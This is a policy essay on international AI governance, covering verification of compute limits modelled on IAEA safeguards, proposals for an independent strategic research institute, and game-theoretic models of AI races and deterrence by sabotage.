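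In the record Baker assembles, IAEA safeguards have worked well at declared sites and much less well at hidden ones. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the ordinary safeguards missed, because negotiators had not designed them to find such sites. The stronger powers that the agency gained in the 1990s have had no known major failure, though hardly any state has tested them. The agency is also slow to reach conclusions using these powers. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted them.

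For AI, inspectors would count chips and large training runs, because data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. A chip can be in only one place at a time, few companies make the advanced ones, and a frontier run needs tens of thousands of them in buildings whose power supply is visible in satellite images.

Much of the nuclear method carries over to AI: declarations, unique identifiers, seals, cameras, visits, satellite pictures and tips from intelligence agencies. Baker calculates very roughly that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. This holds only if the rules cover large-scale development and developers can't get round them with ordinary consumer chips.

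The comparison fails in two ways, though. Plutonium is dangerous whatever its owner intends, but a chip training a model to design weapons looks the same as one forecasting the weather, so inspectors have to find out what the chip computed. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, whereas plutonium doesn't become more powerful every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount of computing language models needed was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer who needed 1,000 chips for a month to get a result would need 125 chips for a month to get the same result two years later.

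Someone would have to keep lowering the limit. Trager and colleagues argue that an international body can set it well only if it knows how efficient the best methods have become, but a company that has just found a way to train ten times more efficiently will not want its rivals to hear of it.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

The main technology still to be invented is a way to prove what a computer did without revealing the model or the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with the Coca-Cola formula. A checking method that is adequate for road traffic data may be useless for a secret like the formula.

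Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above some size unless it passes a safety test. Under one of the two methods that Harack and colleagues describe, China's compliance would work like this:

1. Devices on the network cables of a Chinese data centre turn all the traffic into short codes. Each code works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the data, but it will not match if anyone changes the data later.
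2. China takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard, and to which neither has private access.
3. A computer there confirms that the data match the codes and runs the agreed test.
4. The United States learns whether China followed the rule, and nothing more.

The other method replaces the network devices with security features that some leading chips already have. Both methods require inspectors to examine the hardware and then watch it continuously, because a single unmonitored cable would defeat the codes. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack again argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

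Baker focused on mechanisms inside the chips. Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new ones. Chip makers would have to help, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. But devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work.

The complete system would take much longer. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They say only that states could "maybe" detect AI emergencies by then, and they expect the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited. These estimates use pessimistic technical assumptions, which makes them more believable. But they also assume that governments will pay for the work,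 open their data centres and start soon. Any delay in starting would push the date back by the same amount.

Even a perfect system of this kind would prove only that a developer ran the agreed test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. A rule about the size of a training run avoids this problem because inspectors can measure size, but size is an imperfect guide to danger.

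The other gap is undeclared chips. If the smuggling estimates are roughly right, the first inventory would omit a large and uncertain number of chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to help data-centre operators check where their chips are, but installing it was optional, and a smuggler wouldn't install it. Satellites and intelligence agencies can probably find an undeclared site with 50,000 chips, but a site with 500 would be far harder to find, and the secret nuclear facilities are a discouraging precedent.

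### Does controlling compute mean controlling computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, objects to treating AI as a separate thing to govern. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) he argues that what people call AI is a varied set of applications running on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, and that primitive forms of AI have been part of computing since the 1950s. Controlling AI through its computing power therefore means controlling distributed computing at large. In *Rethinking AI Governance* he concludes that many proposals either can't work or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

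Supporters of adapting existing institutional designs can reply that only the largest training runs need watching. A frontier run occupies an enormous building for months, and few companies can afford one. Most of the world's computers are never used for such runs, so inspectors could ignore phones, laptops, office servers and nearly all data centres, just as nuclear inspectors ignore the small amounts of radioactive material in hospitals.

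I think this succeeds against Mueller's objection as long as dangerous abilities require very large runs.

That may not last. Given the efficiency gains described above, a limit that covers only the largest data centres today would have to fall every year to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary data centres. Developers can also build on a finished model and change its abilities with far less computing than the original training run took.

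A large training run also doesn't have to happen in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a developer who spreads a run across several sites from a community that pools many people's machines. Prime Intellect, a start-up that had raised $20 million, was aiming for models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. A start-up's target is weak evidence, and $20 million is tiny compared with a frontier budget. The single developer is more worrying, because a rich company or a state could split a run among sites that each fall below the limit.

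Harack and colleagues take this seriously enough to assume that splitting a run will reduce efficiency only slightly, so verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They also warn that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, so a strict agreement might have to cover those chips or limit what they can do. This makes their scheme harder to evade, but it gives up much of the reply to Mueller. They answer that cryptography and automatic checks can enforce narrow rules while leaving other computing private. Good cryptography doesn't settle the political question of whether people would trust such a system in thousands of data centres.

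| Condition for verification | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Something physical to count | Present | Advanced chips, from few makers |
| A complete first inventory | Absent | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before any register existed |
| A stable link between quantity and danger | Absent | Developers need less computing each year for the same ability |
| Checks that protect secrets | Absent, but people could create it | Harack and colleagues estimate five years of serious effort |
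| A way to find hidden sites | Unknown | Good prospects for very large sites, poor ones for small |
| Time to respond after a breach | Unknown | Copies of a finished model can spread quickly, and downloadable models trailed by only months in 2025 |
| Rival states that want an agreement | Unknown | Better verification could itself make one more attractive |

### The research both proposals call for

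Both proposals call for some preparatory work before everything is built. Trager and colleagues want agreed standards and agreed methods for testing models, and they suggest exploring a register of AI chips. Harack and colleagues list seven areas for research, including how well chips' security features withstand the most sophisticated attacks, how to build the neutral data centre, and how to monitor data centres in shipping containers that an army could move to undisclosed locations.

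This narrows the dispute with Wallsten, because both sides accept that important knowledge is missing. But the adapters mostly want engineering work, while Wallsten wants to study how states and companies behave. The adapters also want governments to act in the meantime. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start tracking chips and keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing anything they shouldn't.

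There is a good argument for developing verification tools first. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more kinds of agreement politically realistic, and Harack and colleagues credit these methods with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. If inspection tools change what governments will accept, a study of whether Washington and Beijing would sign an AI treaty could be out of date as soon as the tools improved.

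The engineers also need strategic research. Harack and colleagues leave states to decide how certain they must be that a rival is complying, how much delay they can tolerate and how many older or weaker chips to exempt. A device that gives near certainty may reveal more than a government will allow, while one that reveals less may not convince its rival. Engineers can't know which to build until someone finds out what each government would accept and what it would do if it suspected the other of cheating.

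## What strategic research capacity is

Strategic research differs from the other kinds of work that go into governing AI. Suppose, for example, that the United States is considering a rule that developers must test every frontier model for three months before releasing it.

| Kind of work | Question about the three-month rule |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research | How can developers train a model so that it won't help someone make a nerve agent? |
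| Model testing | Would this particular model help? |
| Evidence synthesis | What do published studies agree on about such risks? |
| Regulatory capacity | Does the agency have the staff to read the test results and the power to stop a release? |
| Strategic research | Would Chinese developers use the three months to catch up, and would American ones then rush the tests? |

Researchers could not answer the question about Chinese developers by testing models, because the answer depends on what people in rival companies and governments would do.

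Evidence synthesis comes closest, since it can cover any kind of research, but it depends on research that others have already done. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Wallsten points out that the experts could not say whether those frameworks reduce risk, because hardly anyone has studied this.

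A single scholar with a good library can do strategic research, but sustaining it for years takes organisations that can keep paying researchers and are respected enough that officials read their results before deciding. Like the borrowed designs, this capacity depends on certain conditions. Researchers need information about the companies and states they study, and funders who will tolerate unwelcome findings.

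### Dafoe's research agenda

In a 2017 talk, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". A year later he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda, still gives a good picture of the field. Dafoe separates AI safety, which concerns how people build AI systems, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. He compares AI governance to planning a new city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone who understands where builders and residents will clash, and someone who draws the plan.

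One question on the agenda is whether a race to develop AI becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. This seems likely, since a developer far ahead has more time for caution. If so, the three-month rule could do harm by letting rivals catch up. But Dafoe also cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the racers are far apart.

The agenda doesn't treat borrowed designs as a rival strategy. It describes four possible international bodies:

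1. an agency that sets safety standards
2. one that also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, on the model of the World Trade Organization or the IAEA
3. one strong enough to enforce the rules itself
4. one that owns and controls the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946

Dafoe made an important early case for strategic research, but he also recommended adapting institutional designs. He thought the standards agency "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", and he advised AI researchers to learn from political scientists, and recruit them, instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

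Some of its conclusions did not last. In 2018 Dafoe cited the "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West as a reason for hope. Four years later the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. If strategic findings go out of date this quickly, people who can redo the analysis may be more valuable than any one report.

### Reports or people

Dafoe was making much the same argument by 2020. Under what he called the product model, funders pay for research to answer a specific question, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines. Under his field-building model, most of the benefit comes from researchers learning the subject, meeting officials, earning authority and training their successors. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lay outside the research product. He still advised most researchers to concentrate on producing good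 research, since that is how they acquire expertise and a reputation.

Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any attempt to draft a blueprint many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though the people who tried would learn a great deal. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have known in 1913, such as Soviet espionage and the quarrel over Eastern Europe. Dafoe concluded that experts need to be ready to adapt what they know and to have the trust of the people negotiating. The negotiators of 1946 had such experts, including Robert Oppenheimer, but the negotiations still failed.

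The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's personal estimate, with no calculation behind it, and he was running an institute that trained researchers. He qualified the estimate in a footnote, where he said that written solutions become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer, grows urgent and calls for a document, with drafting a constitution as the extreme case.

Parts of the problem have probably reached that point. Inspectors now know roughly what they would count, and Harack and colleagues could list the research that chip verification still needs. A good technical paper on one of those items is useful even if its author never advises a minister. A treaty between the great powers is much less definite, because nobody knows which states would join or how much computing a dangerous model would need by then. Dafoe's prediction is still a good reason to distrust a detailed blueprint for such a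 treaty, including one from a strategic research institute.

### The case for strategy first

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued in 2019 that strategy research should come before most other research on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. They wrote partly to explain why they were founding Convergence, an organisation for strategy research. They define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". An example is studying how to divide money among existential risks. They would classify the question of how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments as tactics, and most of Wallsten's questions would also fall into that category.

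They argue that people who can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones may do damage that is hard to undo. For instance, a campaigner who approaches the wrong officials can make a government take the subject less seriously. Research is safer because its conclusions are general, so there is time to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.

Rozendal and colleagues expect the returns to strategic research to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while researchers clarify the questions, then speeds up, and slows again once the remaining questions are very hard or detailed. At that stage effort should move to tactics. This curve is hard to use as a guide because a field at the slow start looks much like one stuck on an insoluble problem. People can also learn safely by working in a ministry or observing ICAO's auditors at work, without trying to change anything.

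Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, saw the same ignorance as a funder. The foundation had begun making these grants around 2015 and had trouble finding good ones. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that one reason was that nobody had enough strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals would be worthwhile, or even do more good than harm. This is better evidence for premise R2, that nobody understands the dynamics well enough to choose, than a researcher's request for more research, because a funder looking for ways to spend money has little reason to exaggerate how little anyone knows.

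*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reports responses from 107 of the 229 knowledgeable people its organisers wrote to in late 2022. A survey can show where informed people disagree, but not who is right about how a rival government would respond.

### Wallsten's institution

Wallsten has a specific organisation in mind. Ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers would work there permanently, and another 20 to 30 people would visit each year for three to six months. Scholars would choose their own projects within a shared set of questions, as at the Santa Fe Institute, and they would work well away from Washington and Brussels. Their first task would be a shared vocabulary for AI competition. After that Wallsten suggests four regular outputs:

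- an annual assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks constrain what the companies do
- a library of formal models of AI competition, which the institution would keep up to date
- scenarios for regulators and legislators that separate what people know from what they dispute
- analyses that establish the facts after governance has failed

At full size this would cost $11.62 million a year, including $4.8 million for research. Wallsten says that a $250 million endowment could pay roughly $12 million a year for ever, a payout of 4.8 per cent. Many American universities spend at about that rate. But to keep its value, the fund would have to earn 4.8 per cent above inflation year after year, which depends on good markets. The plan also depends on raising the money. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute hoped for a $300 million endowment, but forty years later the institute operates on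 $9 to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit. Wallsten's detailed budget assumes no endowment income.

Wallsten also thinks the founders should change the design or give it up if nobody can show by the end of year five that the research influenced at least one policy, regulation or company decision. Few institutes accept such a test, but this one is easy to pass, since most think tanks can find one official who used one paper. He wants outside reviewers to judge the result, which would help.

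The test also comes early, in year five. On Wallsten's own schedule, the institution starts with three or four scholars and reaches full strength only in its fourth or fifth year, and he expects the foundational work to take a decade or more. Reviewers would therefore be judging mostly quick, small studies. This would give staff a reason to prefer such studies, encouraging the drift towards manageable questions that he fears most. The test would also miss much of what Dafoe valued, such as a postdoctoral researcher who leaves in year four and advises a treaty negotiator in year eight.

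### Studying strategy without seeing the models

Wallsten argues that the nuclear strategists worked out deterrence without handling nuclear material. They needed to know how destructive the weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what the two governments wanted. He thinks AI strategists can likewise work without access to the models, and that this has an advantage, because a company can't punish them for a critical report by cutting off access.

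This is convincing about the models themselves. Nobody needs to examine a model's inner workings to ask whether Chinese developers would exploit a three-month delay. But RAND's analysts had secret Air Force information about bombers and bases. The AI equivalents are facts such as how far ahead the leading company is, how much computing it uses for safety and how quickly a rival could copy its methods. Companies keep many of these facts private.

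How much this matters depends on the question. In 2025 Sam Coggins and colleagues analysed OpenAI's published safety framework and found that it lets the chief executive override safety decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy that dropped its flat promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, and anyone could compare the two versions. But to learn whether a framework ever delayed a release, an outsider would need internal records or employees willing to talk. The annual assessment, the first of Wallsten's outputs, requires this kind of information, so his institution would need access to companies, though it could do without access to models.

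### Who already does this work

Wallsten says no existing body combines long-term foundational research, technical skill, independence and stable funding. He supports this with an inventory of ten organisations, including the Partnership on AI and the IPCC. The inventory omits GovAI and RAND, two of the closest candidates, although he says elsewhere that both do valuable work on parts of the problem.

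He also calls the first "Oxford's GovAI", but GovAI has been an independent non-profit since 2021. Dafoe said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that it had "almost a dozen" people in 2018. That is close to the fourteen scholars Wallsten wants.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies export controls, computing power and the movement of AI talent. By Wallsten's figures, it raised more than $100 million between 2019 and 2025. That averages over $14 million a year for seven years, more than the institution he proposes would cost, though he puts CSET's annual budget at $8 to $10 million. He says CSET differs from his proposed institution in its focus on security and its heavy reliance on one funder, Open Philanthropy.

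Recent work overlaps with much of his list. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, graded seven companies on safety in 2025 and gave none more than a C+. METR, which tests frontier models, compared the companies' safety frameworks that December and found large differences in the risks they covered. Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023, and found that some had done much better than others.

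In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also proposed a new strategic concept, "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that states will deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Researchers at RAND soon published a critique. This one concept is far from a theory of deterrence, but it is the kind of work Wallsten says the field lacks.

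Wallsten regards most such studies as ad hoc efforts by small teams, and he has a point. Nobody is responsible for repeating the assessments every year with the same method, or for keeping the formal models in one place and comparing them. But a ten-year grant to GovAI or CSET could pay for both. Wallsten answers that talent is scarce and must be concentrated before it can spread. If so, a new institute would have to hire from the existing groups, and some of its output would replace work those groups would have done anyway. His visiting programme reduces this problem, because visitors keep their jobs.

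### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Wallsten wants a freestanding institution largely because of what happened to FHI, which he calls arguably the most influential AI governance group in the world. Oxford closed it in April 2024. In his main account, the cause was a poor fit with the university rather than weak work or lack of money. FHI was an interdisciplinary centre with outside funding and a higher public profile than its host department, in a system designed for managing faculty and degrees.

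Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed FHI, froze the institute's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023. FHI blamed administrative friction, but Wallsten notes in his appendix that some accounts also cite controversies about the director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist remarks in an email he had written in the 1990s. The freeze began more than two years earlier, so the controversy over the email can't have started the trouble, though it may have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for many years, conceded in its final report that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the university.

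The closure therefore only partly supports Wallsten's advice, since better diplomacy or a different director might have saved the institute. GovAI is better evidence for his advice, because it began inside FHI, left Oxford in 2021 and continued after FHI closed. But a freestanding institute has no university to support it through a bad year.

### Money from the companies

Wallsten suggests that AI companies should supply much of the endowment, because they can easily afford it. He argues that they would benefit too, since a preventable disaster could lead to excessive regulation if there were no trusted independent analysis. To keep them from influencing the research, he would put the money in an irrevocable trust. Donors would have no board seats and no veto, and trustees' terms would be staggered so that nobody could replace them all at once.

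His precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Facebook and Instagram about what users may post. Their owner, Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back, but the second payment shows that the trust was too small to fund the board from its income alone. If the board needs a third payment, it will have to ask the company whose decisions it reviews. A full $250 million endowment would avoid this problem, but the mixed funding in Wallsten's appendix would not, because it includes annual fees from corporate partners, who could stop paying.

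Philanthropy has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both FHI and CSET, and *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) also lists it among GovAI's backers. If Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, all three could have suffered, although a foundation at least doesn't sell the products these groups study.

Company money poses the greatest risk at the start. Wallsten cites research showing that founders shape an institution most when they create it. Yet he would begin with a small commitment from two or three AI companies and one or two foundations, then raise the endowment over the first two years by showing early research to possible donors. During those years, the director would choose the first research topics while asking for money from companies that the research might embarrass. Raising the whole endowment first would remove this conflict, but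 Wallsten prefers his order because the Santa Fe Institute's founders proved their idea with a summer workshop before they sought an endowment.

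## Whether the strategic dynamics are understood well enough to choose

Premise R1 claims that the right institution for governing frontier AI depends on how the rivals affect one another. For example, neighbours can settle once which side of a lane to park on, but if they share a well in a dry summer, they need a meter and someone to read it. Political scientists have worked out this idea in some detail for agreements between states.

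### Matching the institution to the problem

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states build institutions deliberately, to advance their own goals. It describes an institution by five features: who may join, how many issues it covers, how far it centralises tasks such as collecting information, how much control each member has over decisions, and how easily the rules can change. It offers sixteen conjectures about which problems lead states to choose which features. The table covers fifteen of them.

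| Problem | What states are expected to choose |
|---|---|
| Members gain a lot by cheating | Fewer members, more linked issues, more centralised tasks |
| Members disagree over who gains most | More members, more linked issues, more flexible rules |
| Many states are involved | More linked issues, more centralised tasks, less control for each state, less flexible rules |
| Nobody is sure what the others are doing | More centralised tasks, especially information |
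| Nobody is sure what the others want | Fewer members, with demanding conditions for joining |
| Nobody is sure what the consequences will be | More centralised tasks, more power for each state to block decisions, more flexible rules |

The sixteenth is that states which contribute more will get more votes, as they do in the International Monetary Fund.

Frontier AI has most of these problems at once, and the conjectures conflict. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring large gains, which favours a small club that can expel cheats. But states disagree about who should profit from AI, which favours a large membership, because more members means more possible trades. Koremenos and colleagues accept that a membership rule can't solve both problems. They suggest a more complicated design, such as a small club that settles the dispute over gains by adding other issues to the negotiation. Someone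 still has to judge which problem is worse, which is good support for R1.

The last three rows of the table bear on R2, the premise that nobody understands the dynamics well enough to choose. The United States may not know whether China is training a model in secret, and inspections would help it find out. It may also not know whether China wants security or dominance. Strict membership conditions would help with this, since a state that means to cheat is less likely to accept them. Finally, it may not know what the next generation of models will be able to do, and for this the theory's recommendation is rules that members can revise.

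The Antarctic Treaty is an example of revisable rules. For its first thirty years, the parties met every two years and could change the agreement only by unanimous consent. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule, and by then the parties knew much more about how the treaty worked. Agreements on commodities such as coffee typically expired after five to seven years, so members had to renegotiate them.

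Ignorance about consequences is therefore a reason to choose a flexible design, and doesn't by itself justify choosing none. This counts against Wallsten's position, but the theory also partly supports him. Koremenos and colleagues expect cautious states to stay out altogether when uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low. Flexibility also has drawbacks, because members can stretch an escape clause to cover whatever they wanted to do anyway, or use a renegotiation to hold out for a bigger share. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in the same journal issue that a country must therefore face some penalty for using an escape clause.

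States may also sign agreements that don't solve the problem. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* calls flexibility the most important feature of the international climate regime and examines how far uncertainty produced it. The regime attracted nearly every country, but global emissions kept rising for decades after the first treaty in 1992. An AI agreement that was as easy to join might also have little effect on what developers do.

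### A race between two developers

A negotiator can use the theory of rational design to know what to look for, but we need a model of the AI race to predict how developers would respond to a particular institution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

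A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much each team minds a rival's win. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. The leader's safety level works out like this:

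1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *L* to the laggard.
2. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard.
3. So the laggard holds back as long as *s* − *L* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore chooses *L*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

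| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

An institution that halves enmity by building trust cuts the risk from 70 to 40 per cent, but one that shares the leader's technology with the laggard without changing anything else raises it to 90 per cent.

In practice, sharing would probably affect both enmity and the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. In the last row, a sharing scheme halves enmity but also shrinks the lead to 0.1, and the risk is 80 per cent, which is higher than with no scheme. For the risk to stay the same, enmity would have to fall in the same proportion as the lead, here to a third of its old level. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, let alone between governments,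 so for technology sharing R2 looks right.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams always increases the risk. If enmity is 1 and capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Wallsten worries that safety requirements could leave development to a few large firms, which would be an advantage in this model.

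All these results depend on strong assumptions:

- The race has one winner, and the highest score always wins.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the disaster is equally bad for everyone.
- Every unit of safety costs one unit of speed.
- The teams choose once and can't make binding agreements.
- Somebody will build the AI, because stopping is not an option.

Several of these fit frontier AI badly. Companies release new models every few months, and more than one of them can do well. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, *e* is small and most of the danger disappears. Some safety work also makes a product better, since customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions.

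The last assumption may matter most for institutions. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both thought they would probably lose control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost everything. Each might then prefer that nobody built it, and race only because it feared the other was racing. Assurance that the other side was not racing would matter more than punishment, and good inspections might provide enough of it to stop the race. But if both governments were determined to win, inspections could make the race more dangerous by revealing that it was close.

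### When information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge could increase the danger. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. They also varied μ, the top of the range that capabilities can take. A high μ means that skill counts for a lot and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks:

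| | No team knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that learn they are level both have a reason to hurry. Compared with each team knowing only its own capabilities, publishing everyone's makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and skill counts for a lot, but safer when enmity is lower.

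*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the earlier model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Instead, a better score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a number *m*, called decisiveness. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

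At high decisiveness and high enmity, the results confirm the earlier warning. States that learn they are close cut safety drastically, because a tiny advantage decides the race. At lower decisiveness, cutting corners helps a state less, so close rivals are more careful. Openness then does more good than harm, because a state that can see it is far behind stops gambling. In the main plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, the switch between net harm and net benefit came at about *m* = 6.

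Two Cold War races illustrate the difference. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force had no way to check, and privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to catch up, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would probably have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that the two countries were close. The Americans, who had been taking their time, launched their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

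Many proposals for governing AI, including registers of large training runs, published test results and inspectors' reports, would reveal how close the competitors are. Whether that helps depends on decisiveness, *m*, which nobody has measured for AI and which may change over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. A disclosure rule that eases the race this year could therefore intensify it a few years later, and the model gives no way to predict when.

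In another version of the model, states other than the winner can also cause a disaster. This suits AI better, because a developer in second place may also be training dangerous models. The danger was greater in this version because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution and so took less care.

### Helping the laggard catch up

Both models discussed so far treat the race as a single choice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can delay deploying a technology while they learn how to make it less risky, and this changes the advice about leads.

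If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. Helping it catch up therefore adds danger, much as in the two-team example above. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard will cut corners for a chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to cut corners.

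Export controls on chips are meant to keep the trailing country behind. In the simpler model, a two-team race, they make everyone safer by protecting the lead. In the second case of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they prolong the period when a frustrated rival is most tempted to take risks. Relations between the United States and China are probably hostile enough, and the gap small enough, that this second case is worth taking seriously. But someone who trusts the simpler model can reasonably support the controls.

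Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a deal that can reduce risk, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because each side would lose by breaking it. It resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up the bomb gained access to civilian nuclear technology. When the prize for being first is very large, though, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

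"Share technology" is too vague a policy for anyone to say whether it helps. Giving a rival better training methods and asking nothing in return matches the case in the two-team race where the risk rose to 90 per cent. Giving it medical or energy applications in exchange for verified restraint could help.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Policy analysts disagree along similar lines. In late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be first to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that such a project would provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. It relies instead on the threat of sabotage mentioned earlier, which it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction".

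Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers already deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence, because each knows that its rivals could easily sabotage its data centres. In their account, a great power that feared a rival's project would first spy on it, then sabotage it covertly, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this deterrence more stable by being clear about what would trigger each response and by building data centres away from cities.

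Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike before its rival finishes its project. They doubted that governments could tell how close a rival was, or that damaging some data centres would reliably stop work that could carry on elsewhere. They also thought the threat could encourage strikes that led to war.

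This disagreement is mostly about facts, and each answer calls for different institutions. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, states should let each other see their largest AI projects, since deterrence fails when nobody notices a state racing ahead. But when decisiveness is high, the same openness leads close rivals to cut corners. Protecting data centres involves a similar trade-off. Better security stops a laggard from stealing the leader's work, but a centre too well protected to sabotage would weaken the deterrent.

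RAND's critics seem to have the stronger argument about stability. A threat to bomb a data centre is believable only if the government making it would risk war over an intelligence estimate, and governments have often misjudged their rivals' progress, as the Air Force did in its missile estimates. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

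### Measures that help in every model

Supporters of adaptation can answer that they don't need to know which model is right if some measures help in all of them. The calculations below extend Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's two-team race to test five such candidate measures. Each calculation starts from a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, where the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

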